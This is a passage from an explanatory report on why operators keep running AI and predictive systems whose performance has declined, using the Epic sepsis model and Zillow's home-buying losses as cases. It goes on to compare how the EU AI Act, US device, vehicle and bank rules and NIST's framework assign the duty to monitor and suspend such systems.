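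According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version for live predictions by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Michigan had gone back to the original at some point after its 2020 pause. All four systems used the original for alerts until they switched. Michigan switched in November 2024, more than three years after the hospital's own researchers reported that the original missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

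This shows only that hospitals kept using the original when its developer offered a better version, not that the original had declined. Nobody knows whether or how much that harmed patients. The 2026 study wasn't designed to measure deaths or other effects on health, and the 2021 study measured missed predictions rather than missed treatment.

The 2026 study suggests why a hospital might delay switching. All four systems adjusted the new version to their own past records before using it, which takes data and skilled staff. In a patient's first hour, the new version also needs a blood count to make a reliable prediction. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began in that hour without a blood count, so the researchers had to leave them out of the comparison.

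### Zillow's losses on houses

Zillow, a US property website, ran a business called Zillow Offers that bought, renovated and resold homes. It could make money only if it predicted resale prices well. Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 in the third quarter of 2021.

On 18 October 2021, Zillow stopped signing contracts to buy homes, blaming a shortage of capacity for renovation and other work. On 2 November, Zillow Group (2021) disclosed that it had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for, and announced that it would close its home-buying business. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million for the third quarter alone.

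Zillow Group expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. It kept buying after it stopped making offers because it had already signed the contracts. It later reported that its fourth-quarter losses on homes were smaller than expected.

Zillow Group's 2021 annual report, *Form 10-K*, puts the full-year write-down at $407.9 million. Closing the business had cost another $71.2 million in impairment and restructuring by the end of December, and Zillow planned to cut about a quarter of its workforce. Its homes division lost $881.5 million before tax. Write-downs made up less than half of that, and the division had also lost $320 million in 2020, so bad price forecasts can't explain the whole loss.

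#### Did the forecasts fail, or did Zillow buy too aggressively?

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said that the unpredictability of home prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". The company's annual report also cites limited capacity, the pandemic and shortages of labour and supplies. By the company's account, an unusual market made a reasonable forecasting system unreliable.

Investors suing Zillow blame its managers, according to a federal court's *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024). They allege that Zillow aimed to buy 5,000 homes a month but was falling behind its competitors by early 2021, so it started "Project Ketchup" to buy homes faster. Until then, an algorithm and specialist pricing analysts had set its offers. The project added systematic "overlays" to the price.

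The investors allege that the overlays raised offers 4% to 8% above the algorithm's recommendations, according to Midpage's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc*, a summary of an earlier ruling. They also say that Zillow cut back renovations and paid contractors less. Some contractors then refused the work, which left Zillow with a backlog of homes it couldn't sell.

The investors also fault the algorithm. Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed* reports their allegation that Zillow missed its buying targets in June 2021 because the algorithm had underestimated how fast prices were rising. If so, both explanations may be partly right, in that the model fell behind a changing market and managers then added too large a correction.

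By a rough calculation, the alleged overlays could account for anything from half to nearly all of the $304 million write-down, if Zillow applied them to every home. The write-down comes to about $31,400 for each of the 9,680 homes bought that quarter, or 8% of Zillow's average selling price in 2021. Overlays of 4% to 8% would have added about $15,500 to $31,000 to the price of an average-priced home. But the write-down also allows for selling costs, and the algorithm's price may have been too high even before the overlay.

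Separating the two causes would require comparing the algorithm's original price for each home with the price Zillow paid and the price at which it sold. If Zillow would have lost money even at the algorithm's price, the forecast was at fault, but if only the overlay turned a profit into a loss, the managers were at fault.

No court has decided whether the allegations are true. Shearman & Sterling's *Western District Of Washington Largely Declines To Dismiss Putative Class Action* says the judge found Zillow's statements about its algorithms potentially misleading, because people had allegedly added to the prices. Zillow has asked the US Supreme Court to review a 2025 appeal decision in the case, according to the court's *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger* (2026). Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* reports the trial is due in September 2027.

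Forecast errors alone poorly explain the size of the loss. Zillow chose how many homes to buy, and it bought more than three times as many as it sold while it lacked enough capacity to renovate them. At that rate, each extra month of buying added about $100 million to the write-down.

Zillow could also have overpaid without any drift or overlays, because owners choose which offers to accept. Suppose a model values half of all homes 7% too high and the other half 7% too low. If 80% of owners accept the high offers and 20% accept the low ones, the company pays 4.2% too much on average. Zillow's public estimates, which weren't the same as its final offers, were wrong by more than 7.26% for half of the homes that weren't on the market.

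### How many operators monitor their models?

It is hard to say how often operators would notice a decline. Wong and colleagues (2026) write that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without validating them internally, citing a 2025 paper by Nong and colleagues on how US hospitals use and evaluate predictive models. Testing a model before launch is different from monitoring it afterwards, but a hospital that does neither has no baseline for measuring a decline.

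Sconfienza (2026), in *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention*, writes that many institutions use AI without a sustainable way of monitoring it, so models may stay in use while they get worse unnoticed. This is one radiologist's expert judgement, based on a selective reading of the literature, and not a measurement of what share of hospitals monitor their models.

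### Silent errors and late outcomes

Michigan's nurses noticed the extra alerts because they had to deal with each one. Nobody is notified when a model misses a case. Before the pandemic the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and measuring this took a study of more than 38,000 hospital stays. Operators are therefore likely to notice excess alerts much sooner than missed cases.

In experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, partial data misled language-model agents more often than an outright refusal did, which also supports this explanation. Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults that led to its users' complaints in 2025.

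Late labels add to the delay. Zillow learned a home's resale price only when it sold the home, and in the third quarter it was buying homes much faster than it was selling them. It could make thousands of new purchases before it knew how earlier ones had turned out. We can only infer how much this delayed its decision to stop, because Zillow could also follow prices in the wider market.

### When nobody is clearly responsible

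Even a visible decline may continue if nobody has the job of acting on it. Sconfienza recommends making someone responsible for monitoring each model and setting "stop rules" in advance. Finlayson and colleagues recommend a committee that oversees clinical AI, makes it easy for staff to report problems, and acknowledges their reports. Michigan had such a committee, and it acted within weeks, but a single case without a comparison can't show that the committee was the reason for the quick response.

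Responsibility is harder to assign when one organisation builds the model and another runs it. Davis and colleagues say hospitals have both a right and a duty to monitor the models they use, whoever made them. But a hospital that finds a problem may be unable to fix it because of the licence or because the developer hasn't documented how it trained the model. Finlayson and colleagues also assign monitoring to the hospital, but they say in their checklist that vendors will commonly provide updated figures on local performance.

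A hospital may therefore wait for the vendor's figures while the vendor waits for the hospital's complaints. This is an inference from how they divide the work, and nobody has shown that it happened with the sepsis model. But no outside body was in a position to monitor the model instead. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that 170 hospitals and care providers had adopted Epic's tool, yet no formal system monitored its performance across sites.

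Some developers do maintain their models. Davis and colleagues describe a US surgical quality programme that updates its risk models twice a year. The programme posts a banner about recent changes on its online calculator, so surgeons know why a familiar patient profile may now get a different score, and asks them to report any concerns.

### No working fallback, and money already spent

Operators may also keep a weak model because they can't easily work without it. In the 2026 sepsis study, the researchers would have liked to test both versions silently, without sending alerts to staff, but couldn't because the hospitals were "dependent on these models for clinical care". The researchers don't say whether staff had lost the skill to spot sepsis unaided or the hospitals had simply built their routines around the alerts.

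Research on mammography gives some support to the idea that automation can weaken people's ability to take over from a system. Finlayson and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists who relied too heavily on a computer-aided detection system became less sensitive to disease. That evidence is about radiologists using the system, so it doesn't show whether they would do worse after it is switched off.

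Money already spent is a weaker explanation. Suppose the insurer in the earlier example spent $2 million building its claims model. Its decision should take into account the $30,000 it would have to spend on switching, but not the $2 million, which is gone whether or not it keeps the model. People often confuse the two kinds of spending, and a manager who argued for the $2 million may not want to admit that it was wasted.

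The Zillow and sepsis cases offer no direct evidence of this. Zillow closed its house-buying business despite investing heavily in it. The hospitals that kept the original sepsis model may have been avoiding the cost of adjusting a new one, which is a legitimate reason to wait. Zillow's alleged rush to catch up with competitors suggests a different pressure. A company with a public growth target may find it easier to override a model that slows its growth than to change the target.

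### Ignored alarms and misplaced trust

About 12% of the hospital stays that the original sepsis model flagged at Michigan involved sepsis. If each alert independently has a 12% chance of being right, there is more than a one in four chance that a nurse's next ten alerts will all be false. A nurse who had just had ten false alarms would naturally respond more slowly to the eleventh alert.

The 2021 study calls this burden alert fatigue. It measured how many alerts the model produced and how many were right, but not whether nurses stopped responding. An engineer who receives many false warnings about model drift may begin to ignore them, but the sepsis studies don't test this.

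Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by silencing repeats. Wong and colleagues (2026) simulated a rule that blocked further alerts for a patient for eight hours after the first. It cut the total substantially, but most of the remaining alerts were still false. Wong and colleagues suggest adding a check by a bedside nurse or a short team meeting to sort the true alerts from the false.

People can also trust a system too much. Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, define automation bias as the tendency to favour an AI system's decisions over human ones. They warn that it may get worse when radiologists are tired or too few to supervise the system. The paper, a joint statement by five radiology societies, includes no measurements of its own, but the mammography evidence is consistent with it.

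Staff on a ward might ignore many of the alerts but still assume a patient is safe when there is no alert. The second mistake could be more dangerous with a model that misses two-thirds of cases.

### When continuing was reasonable

Keeping the sepsis model could be defensible even for a hospital that knew its weaknesses. By the net-benefit rule, the alerts are worth having if the share that are correct is higher than the lowest risk at which staff would act. At Michigan that share was about 12%, or 2.6% if only patients who hadn't received timely antibiotics count. At the lower figure, giving strong antibiotics to 38 people to help one would be hard to justify, but a two-minute bedside check might be worthwhile if nurses have the time.

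In April 2020, many of them may not have had it. But the 24 hospitals didn't all face the same problem. The share of patients with alerts generally rose at the larger hospitals, while the smaller ones varied much more. If every hospital had followed Michigan, some would have lost a warning system that was causing them no extra work.

Switching a model off after every bad month would also be a mistake, especially in a small hospital. Suppose a model catches 60% of sepsis cases and the hospital treats 20 cases a month. The model will catch 12 on average, but the monthly count will often vary between 8 and 16 by chance. Davis and colleagues warn that small organisations may be unable to tell a real decline from this kind of variation, and suggest that hospitals could pool their data.

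A hospital can also pause the alerts while still gathering the evidence it needs to decide what to do next. When the four health systems moved to the new sepsis model, they kept the original running in the background, producing scores but no alerts. A hospital that did the same during a pause could compare those scores with later diagnoses and restart the alerts if the model proved accurate enough.

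Zillow had fewer options once it had signed contracts. It knew how to stop making offers, because it had paused buying in early 2020 in response to public health orders and resumed in every market by that August. But in late 2021, thousands of owners may have been relying on sales Zillow had already agreed to. It completed the last of these purchases in January 2022, three months after it stopped signing new contracts.

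## What do laws and regulators require of those who run a degraded system?

Few laws mention drift or silent faults. Regulators require somebody to monitor how a system performs, report harm and correct defects, but they differ on who must do this. The EU gives the operator of a high-risk AI system its own duty to stop using it. US rules on medical devices and cars put most of the responsibility on the manufacturer, while US banks largely set their own rules for models whose performance declines.

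The last row of the table is a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US standards agency.

| | Who must monitor | What triggers action | Who must suspend or correct | What can follow if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Developer and operator | An unacceptable risk, a breach of the Act or a serious incident | Operator suspends use; developer corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
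| US medical device law | Mainly the manufacturer | A death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause one | Manufacturer; the FDA can order a recall | Seizure, court orders, civil penalties |
| US vehicle law | Manufacturer | A defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk | Manufacturer; NHTSA can order a recall | Civil penalties that can exceed $130 million |
| US bank guidance | Bank | The bank's own thresholds | Bank | Nothing for ignoring the guidance, but regulators can act against unsafe practices |
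| NIST framework | Any organisation that adopts it | Performance inconsistent with intended use | Whoever the organisation has put in charge | Nothing |

### The EU's duty to stop

The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to high-risk systems. These include systems used in hiring, credit and policing (listed in Annex III) and AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). A coding assistant isn't normally high-risk, so these duties wouldn't have covered the faults in Claude Code. The duties mostly don't apply to cars either, because the EU regulates cars through separate vehicle law.

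The EU AI Act calls the developer the provider and the operator the deployer. Under Article 15, the developer must design a high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its life and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to provide this resilience, but the Act doesn't require them. The developer must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

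Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after it is sold. If the developer has reason to think that the system no longer complies with the Act, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately. Article 73 requires it to report serious incidents to the national regulator, usually within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died.

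The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the operator to monitor the system as the instructions describe and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The operator must also make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. This duty could cover a case like Vanderbilt's, where the hospital applied a suicide-risk model to a much broader group of patients.

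If the operator has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the regulator and the developer or distributor without undue delay. The Act takes its definition of risk from EU product law, where risk means potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. When accuracy falls, the operator therefore has to judge how that could harm people, because the fall alone doesn't trigger the duty.

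#### The new dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The delay covers Articles 15, 20 and 26. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, but they probably have little to apply to before the new dates, because they cover only high-risk systems and the article that defines those systems is also delayed.

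The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. That leaves developers of Annex III systems three months to use it.

The Commission can also limit the developer's duties under Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law already gives equal protection. It could therefore limit the developer's duty to correct a faulty system, but not the operator's duty to suspend it, which is in Article 26.

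The amendment also clarifies a grace period for older systems. If a developer put the first unit of a model on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Drift doesn't change a model's design, but retraining might, so a developer could keep the exemption by letting an old model decline and lose it by repairing the model. The European Union doesn't say whether retraining on newer data counts as a significant change.

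### A hospital whose alerts have declined

Suppose a hospital in the EU buys a new sepsis alert model in 2029. According to its instructions, the model catches 80% of sepsis cases. The hospital reviews its last 100 sepsis cases and finds that the model caught 62. Chance alone would almost never produce a result that low if the true rate were still 80%.

The model is probably high-risk. *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital "In-House" Medical Device Development and Implementation* (Schönfelder, Eberlein-Gonska and colleagues, 2026) counts AI medical devices in class IIa and above as high-risk. EU device law puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in those classes. The hospital's duties would therefore have begun in August 2028.

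The hospital should send its figures to the developer, but whether it must also suspend the alerts depends on how staff use them. If nurses still check every patient on schedule, the alerts are an extra safeguard, and turning them off would lose 62 warnings in every 100 cases. If they have stopped checking patients who have no alert, the 38 patients the model misses may wait longer for treatment than they would with no model.

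If the hospital decides the risk is unacceptable, it has to stop using the model and inform the regulator. Article 26 contains no exception for a hospital whose fallback is worse than the model. But the hospital could argue that a risk is unacceptable only if patients would be safer without the model.

The developer then has to find out whether the problem is local. If the hospital's laboratory has changed its units, the model may still work elsewhere, and the hospital has to correct its own data. If the disease has changed, other hospitals probably have the same problem, and the developer may have to correct or withdraw the model everywhere.

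Retraining the model itself could make the hospital legally responsible as a developer. Under the 2026 amendment, the original developer would then have to give the hospital technical documentation, information about known failure modes, and access for testing. This duty doesn't entitle the hospital to retrain a model if the licence forbids it.

If a patient dies after a missed alert, the hospital must tell the developer immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the regulator. The developer would report the death mainly under the EU's medical device rules, because the AI Act limits its separate reporting duty for devices.

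The maximum fine for breaking Article 26 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But each member state decides whether it can fine public bodies, so a public hospital might face no fine.

If the hospital had instead bought the model in 2027, the grace period would cover it until its design changed significantly, although the 2024 Act set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. Medical device law would apply throughout.

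### US rules for medical AI

In the US, medical device manufacturers must tell the FDA, usually within 30 days, about any death or serious injury involving their devices and any malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries within ten working days, but they don't have to report a malfunction that hasn't seriously hurt anyone.

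A US hospital that made the same discovery as the one in the EU example might therefore have no duty to report it under these rules. The hospital would first have to connect a missed alert to a death or serious injury, which is difficult because sepsis can kill patients even when staff respond in time. The reporting rules also don't require the hospital to suspend the model.

Some hospital software isn't legally a medical device. Congress excluded certain programs that help doctors make decisions, provided doctors can check the basis for each recommendation themselves.

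The FDA can order a recall if a device will probably cause serious harm or death, but manufacturers start most recalls themselves. In nonbinding draft guidance from January 2025, the agency recommended that developers of medical AI plan how they will monitor its performance after launch.

#### Approving repairs in advance

A manufacturer normally needs the FDA's permission before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. This can delay repairs to a drifting model. Since 2022, the law has let the agency approve certain changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan.

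The manufacturer's plan describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. Suppose a plan allows retraining on newer records if the new version catches at least 85% of cases and raises no alert for at least 90% of healthy patients. A version that scores 87% and 92% can go into use without another application, but one that scores 87% and 88% can't.

These limits apply to the new version, not the one already in use. If the old version has fallen to 70% and the retrained one reaches only 83%, the plan blocks the better model but doesn't necessarily require anyone to switch off the worse one. The FDA can require a plan to include a notice when the device doesn't work as intended, but that is different from a duty to stop.

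Hospitals may also face lawsuits. Brady and colleagues note that when care falls below an acceptable standard, liability may extend from the doctor to the developer and the organisation that introduced the AI. A hospital that knew the AI's performance had declined and did nothing would presumably be in a weaker position, so the threat of lawsuits could encourage monitoring, but it could also discourage hospitals from looking for problems they would then have to explain.

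### Recalls of cars

Under US vehicle law, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days, notify owners and provide a free remedy. If the manufacturer disagrees that there is a defect, NHTSA can make its own finding and order a recall, which the manufacturer can challenge in court. NHTSA also requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance systems.

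Owners who ignore a recall notice can generally keep driving the car and using any automated features that still work. But states can stop a robotaxi operator directly by suspending its permit, as California did with Cruise.

In a 1975 case about General Motors wheels, a federal appeals court held that a vehicle has a defect if it suffers a "significant number of failures" in normal use. The court declined to set a number, saying that what counts as significant depends on the failure rate, how often comparable parts fail and how important the part is to safety. A steering fault can therefore justify a recall at a much lower failure rate than a radio fault.

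This test is harder to apply to driver-assistance software than to a wheel. Investigators can count broken wheels, but the public evidence in the Tesla investigation doesn't reveal a failure rate.

### What replaced the 2011 bank guidance

Until April 2026, US banks followed SR 11-7, guidance on model risk from 2011. The Federal Reserve and the two other federal bank regulators then replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance covers conventional AI models but excludes generative AI and agents.

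A bank should check whether each of its models still works as expected, including models it buys from other companies. If a model's errors stay outside the bank's own thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model, depending on the bank's policy on model deterioration.

Two banks could therefore respond differently to the same decline. If a model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default and 3% do, defaults are 50% above the forecast. A bank whose policy is to investigate at 25% above the forecast would have to act, while a bank with a threshold of 100% would not.

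One response the regulators mention is an overlay, a manual adjustment to the model's output. An overlay can quickly correct a known bias, but the allegations against Zillow suggest that managers can also use one to get the answer they want. The regulators recommend "effective challenge" by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough influence to get a model changed.

The 2011 guidance told banks to review each model at least once a year, while the new version lets the timing vary with the model. Supervisors will not criticize banks simply for not following the new version, but the Federal Reserve says regulators can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model management. Other laws also apply. For example, the CFPB issued an order against Equifax over wrong credit scores.

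The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models and its examiners' booklet on model risk. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative systems and agents, which their guidance leaves out. For now, a bank whose AI customer-service agent starts giving worse answers has to rely on its general risk management.

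### NIST's voluntary framework

NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations have a way to override, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance is inconsistent with its intended use, and that they decide in advance who is responsible for doing so. If severe harm is happening or imminent, the organisation should safely stop using the system until it can manage the risk. But the framework leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

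*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a later NIST report, shows why many organisations might find this advice hard to follow. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and lists performance baselines and thresholds as a gap in current practice. Participants wanted thresholds that would trigger a correction or a review, but one said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

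The report collects experts' concerns but doesn't measure how many organisations lack thresholds. It also focuses mainly on generative AI, where true labels are often scarce. Still, it suggests that a recommendation to switch off systems that don't perform as intended is of limited use to an organisation that never measured how they performed initially.

### Is there a number at which a system must stop?

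None of these five regimes sets a general threshold for accuracy, calibration or any other performance measure at which a degraded system must stop. The numbers they set are mostly deadlines and fines. Companies supply their own performance figures, such as the accuracy a developer declares under the AI Act or the thresholds a bank chooses.

The operator therefore decides first whether to stop the system under the AI Act, the manufacturer does under US device and vehicle law, and the bank does under the bank guidance. Regulators can overrule these decisions in most cases, but usually only after learning of the problem. If the fault is silent, that may be long after the decline began.

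#### The case for fixed limits

An operator that chooses its own limit can also change it when the limit becomes inconvenient, and continuing to run the degraded system often saves money. A legal limit would reduce that temptation and give regulators something to check.

One participant in the NIST workshops asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring when there were so many compliance failures. Others said that companies had little reason to report incidents and that much of the relevant information was proprietary.

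Fixed limits could also help small operators, which may not have the staff to work out their own. If all hospitals measured the same thing in the same way, a regulator could notice when a model's performance declined in many of them at once.

#### The case for leaving limits to the operator

The right limit depends on the fallback, which varies by operator. If a regulator had banned sepsis models that catch fewer than half of cases, Michigan's hospital would have had to switch off its original model, which caught only a third. But no study has shown whether its patients would have been better or worse off without the alerts. Switching off such a model might make little difference at a hospital with plenty of experienced nurses, but it might deprive an understaffed one of a useful warning.

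A hospital can also break a simple limit by chance. In the earlier example of a small hospital with 20 sepsis cases a month, a model that catches 60% on average will catch fewer than half in about one month out of eight. The hospital would have about an 80% chance of breaking the rule at least once a year, even though the model hadn't changed. With 200 cases a month, the chance in any given month would be only about 0.2%. A workable rule would have to specify the number of cases and the evidence needed, as well as the percentage.

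A limit on false alarms could be worse, because it might force a hospital to switch off a model that was working. When a correct warning leads to successful treatment, the warning can look false in the records.

Operators can also meet a target without improving the system. Rao and colleagues report that participants raised Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes unreliable once people are under pressure to meet it. For example, a hospital could raise its catch rate by lowering the alert threshold, but leave nurses with far more false alarms.

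#### Limits that a regulator approves

Aviation combines the two approaches. For each type of aircraft, regulators approve a list of equipment that may be out of order when the plane takes off, often with a repair deadline, which for many items is three or ten days. An airline can fly with a known fault, but it can't decide after the fault appears how long to leave it unrepaired.

This would suit partial faults, such as a broken sensor, better than drift. Engineers can identify a broken sensor and can test in advance how the system runs without it, whereas drift may have no clear starting date and no single part to repair.

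A regulator could require each operator to propose a drift limit before launch, along with the measurement behind it, the fallback and a deadline for review. Crossing the limit would require a prompt decision instead of an automatic stop. The FDA already does something similar when it approves the tests that a retrained model must pass.

The regulator would need enough expertise to reject weak proposals, because an operator could propose a limit so low that its system would never cross it. The regulator would also need to allow for emergencies. In April 2020, for example, a hospital might reasonably have wanted to pause its alerts, change the threshold or keep using a model that had crossed its limit, depending on how many nurses it had that week.
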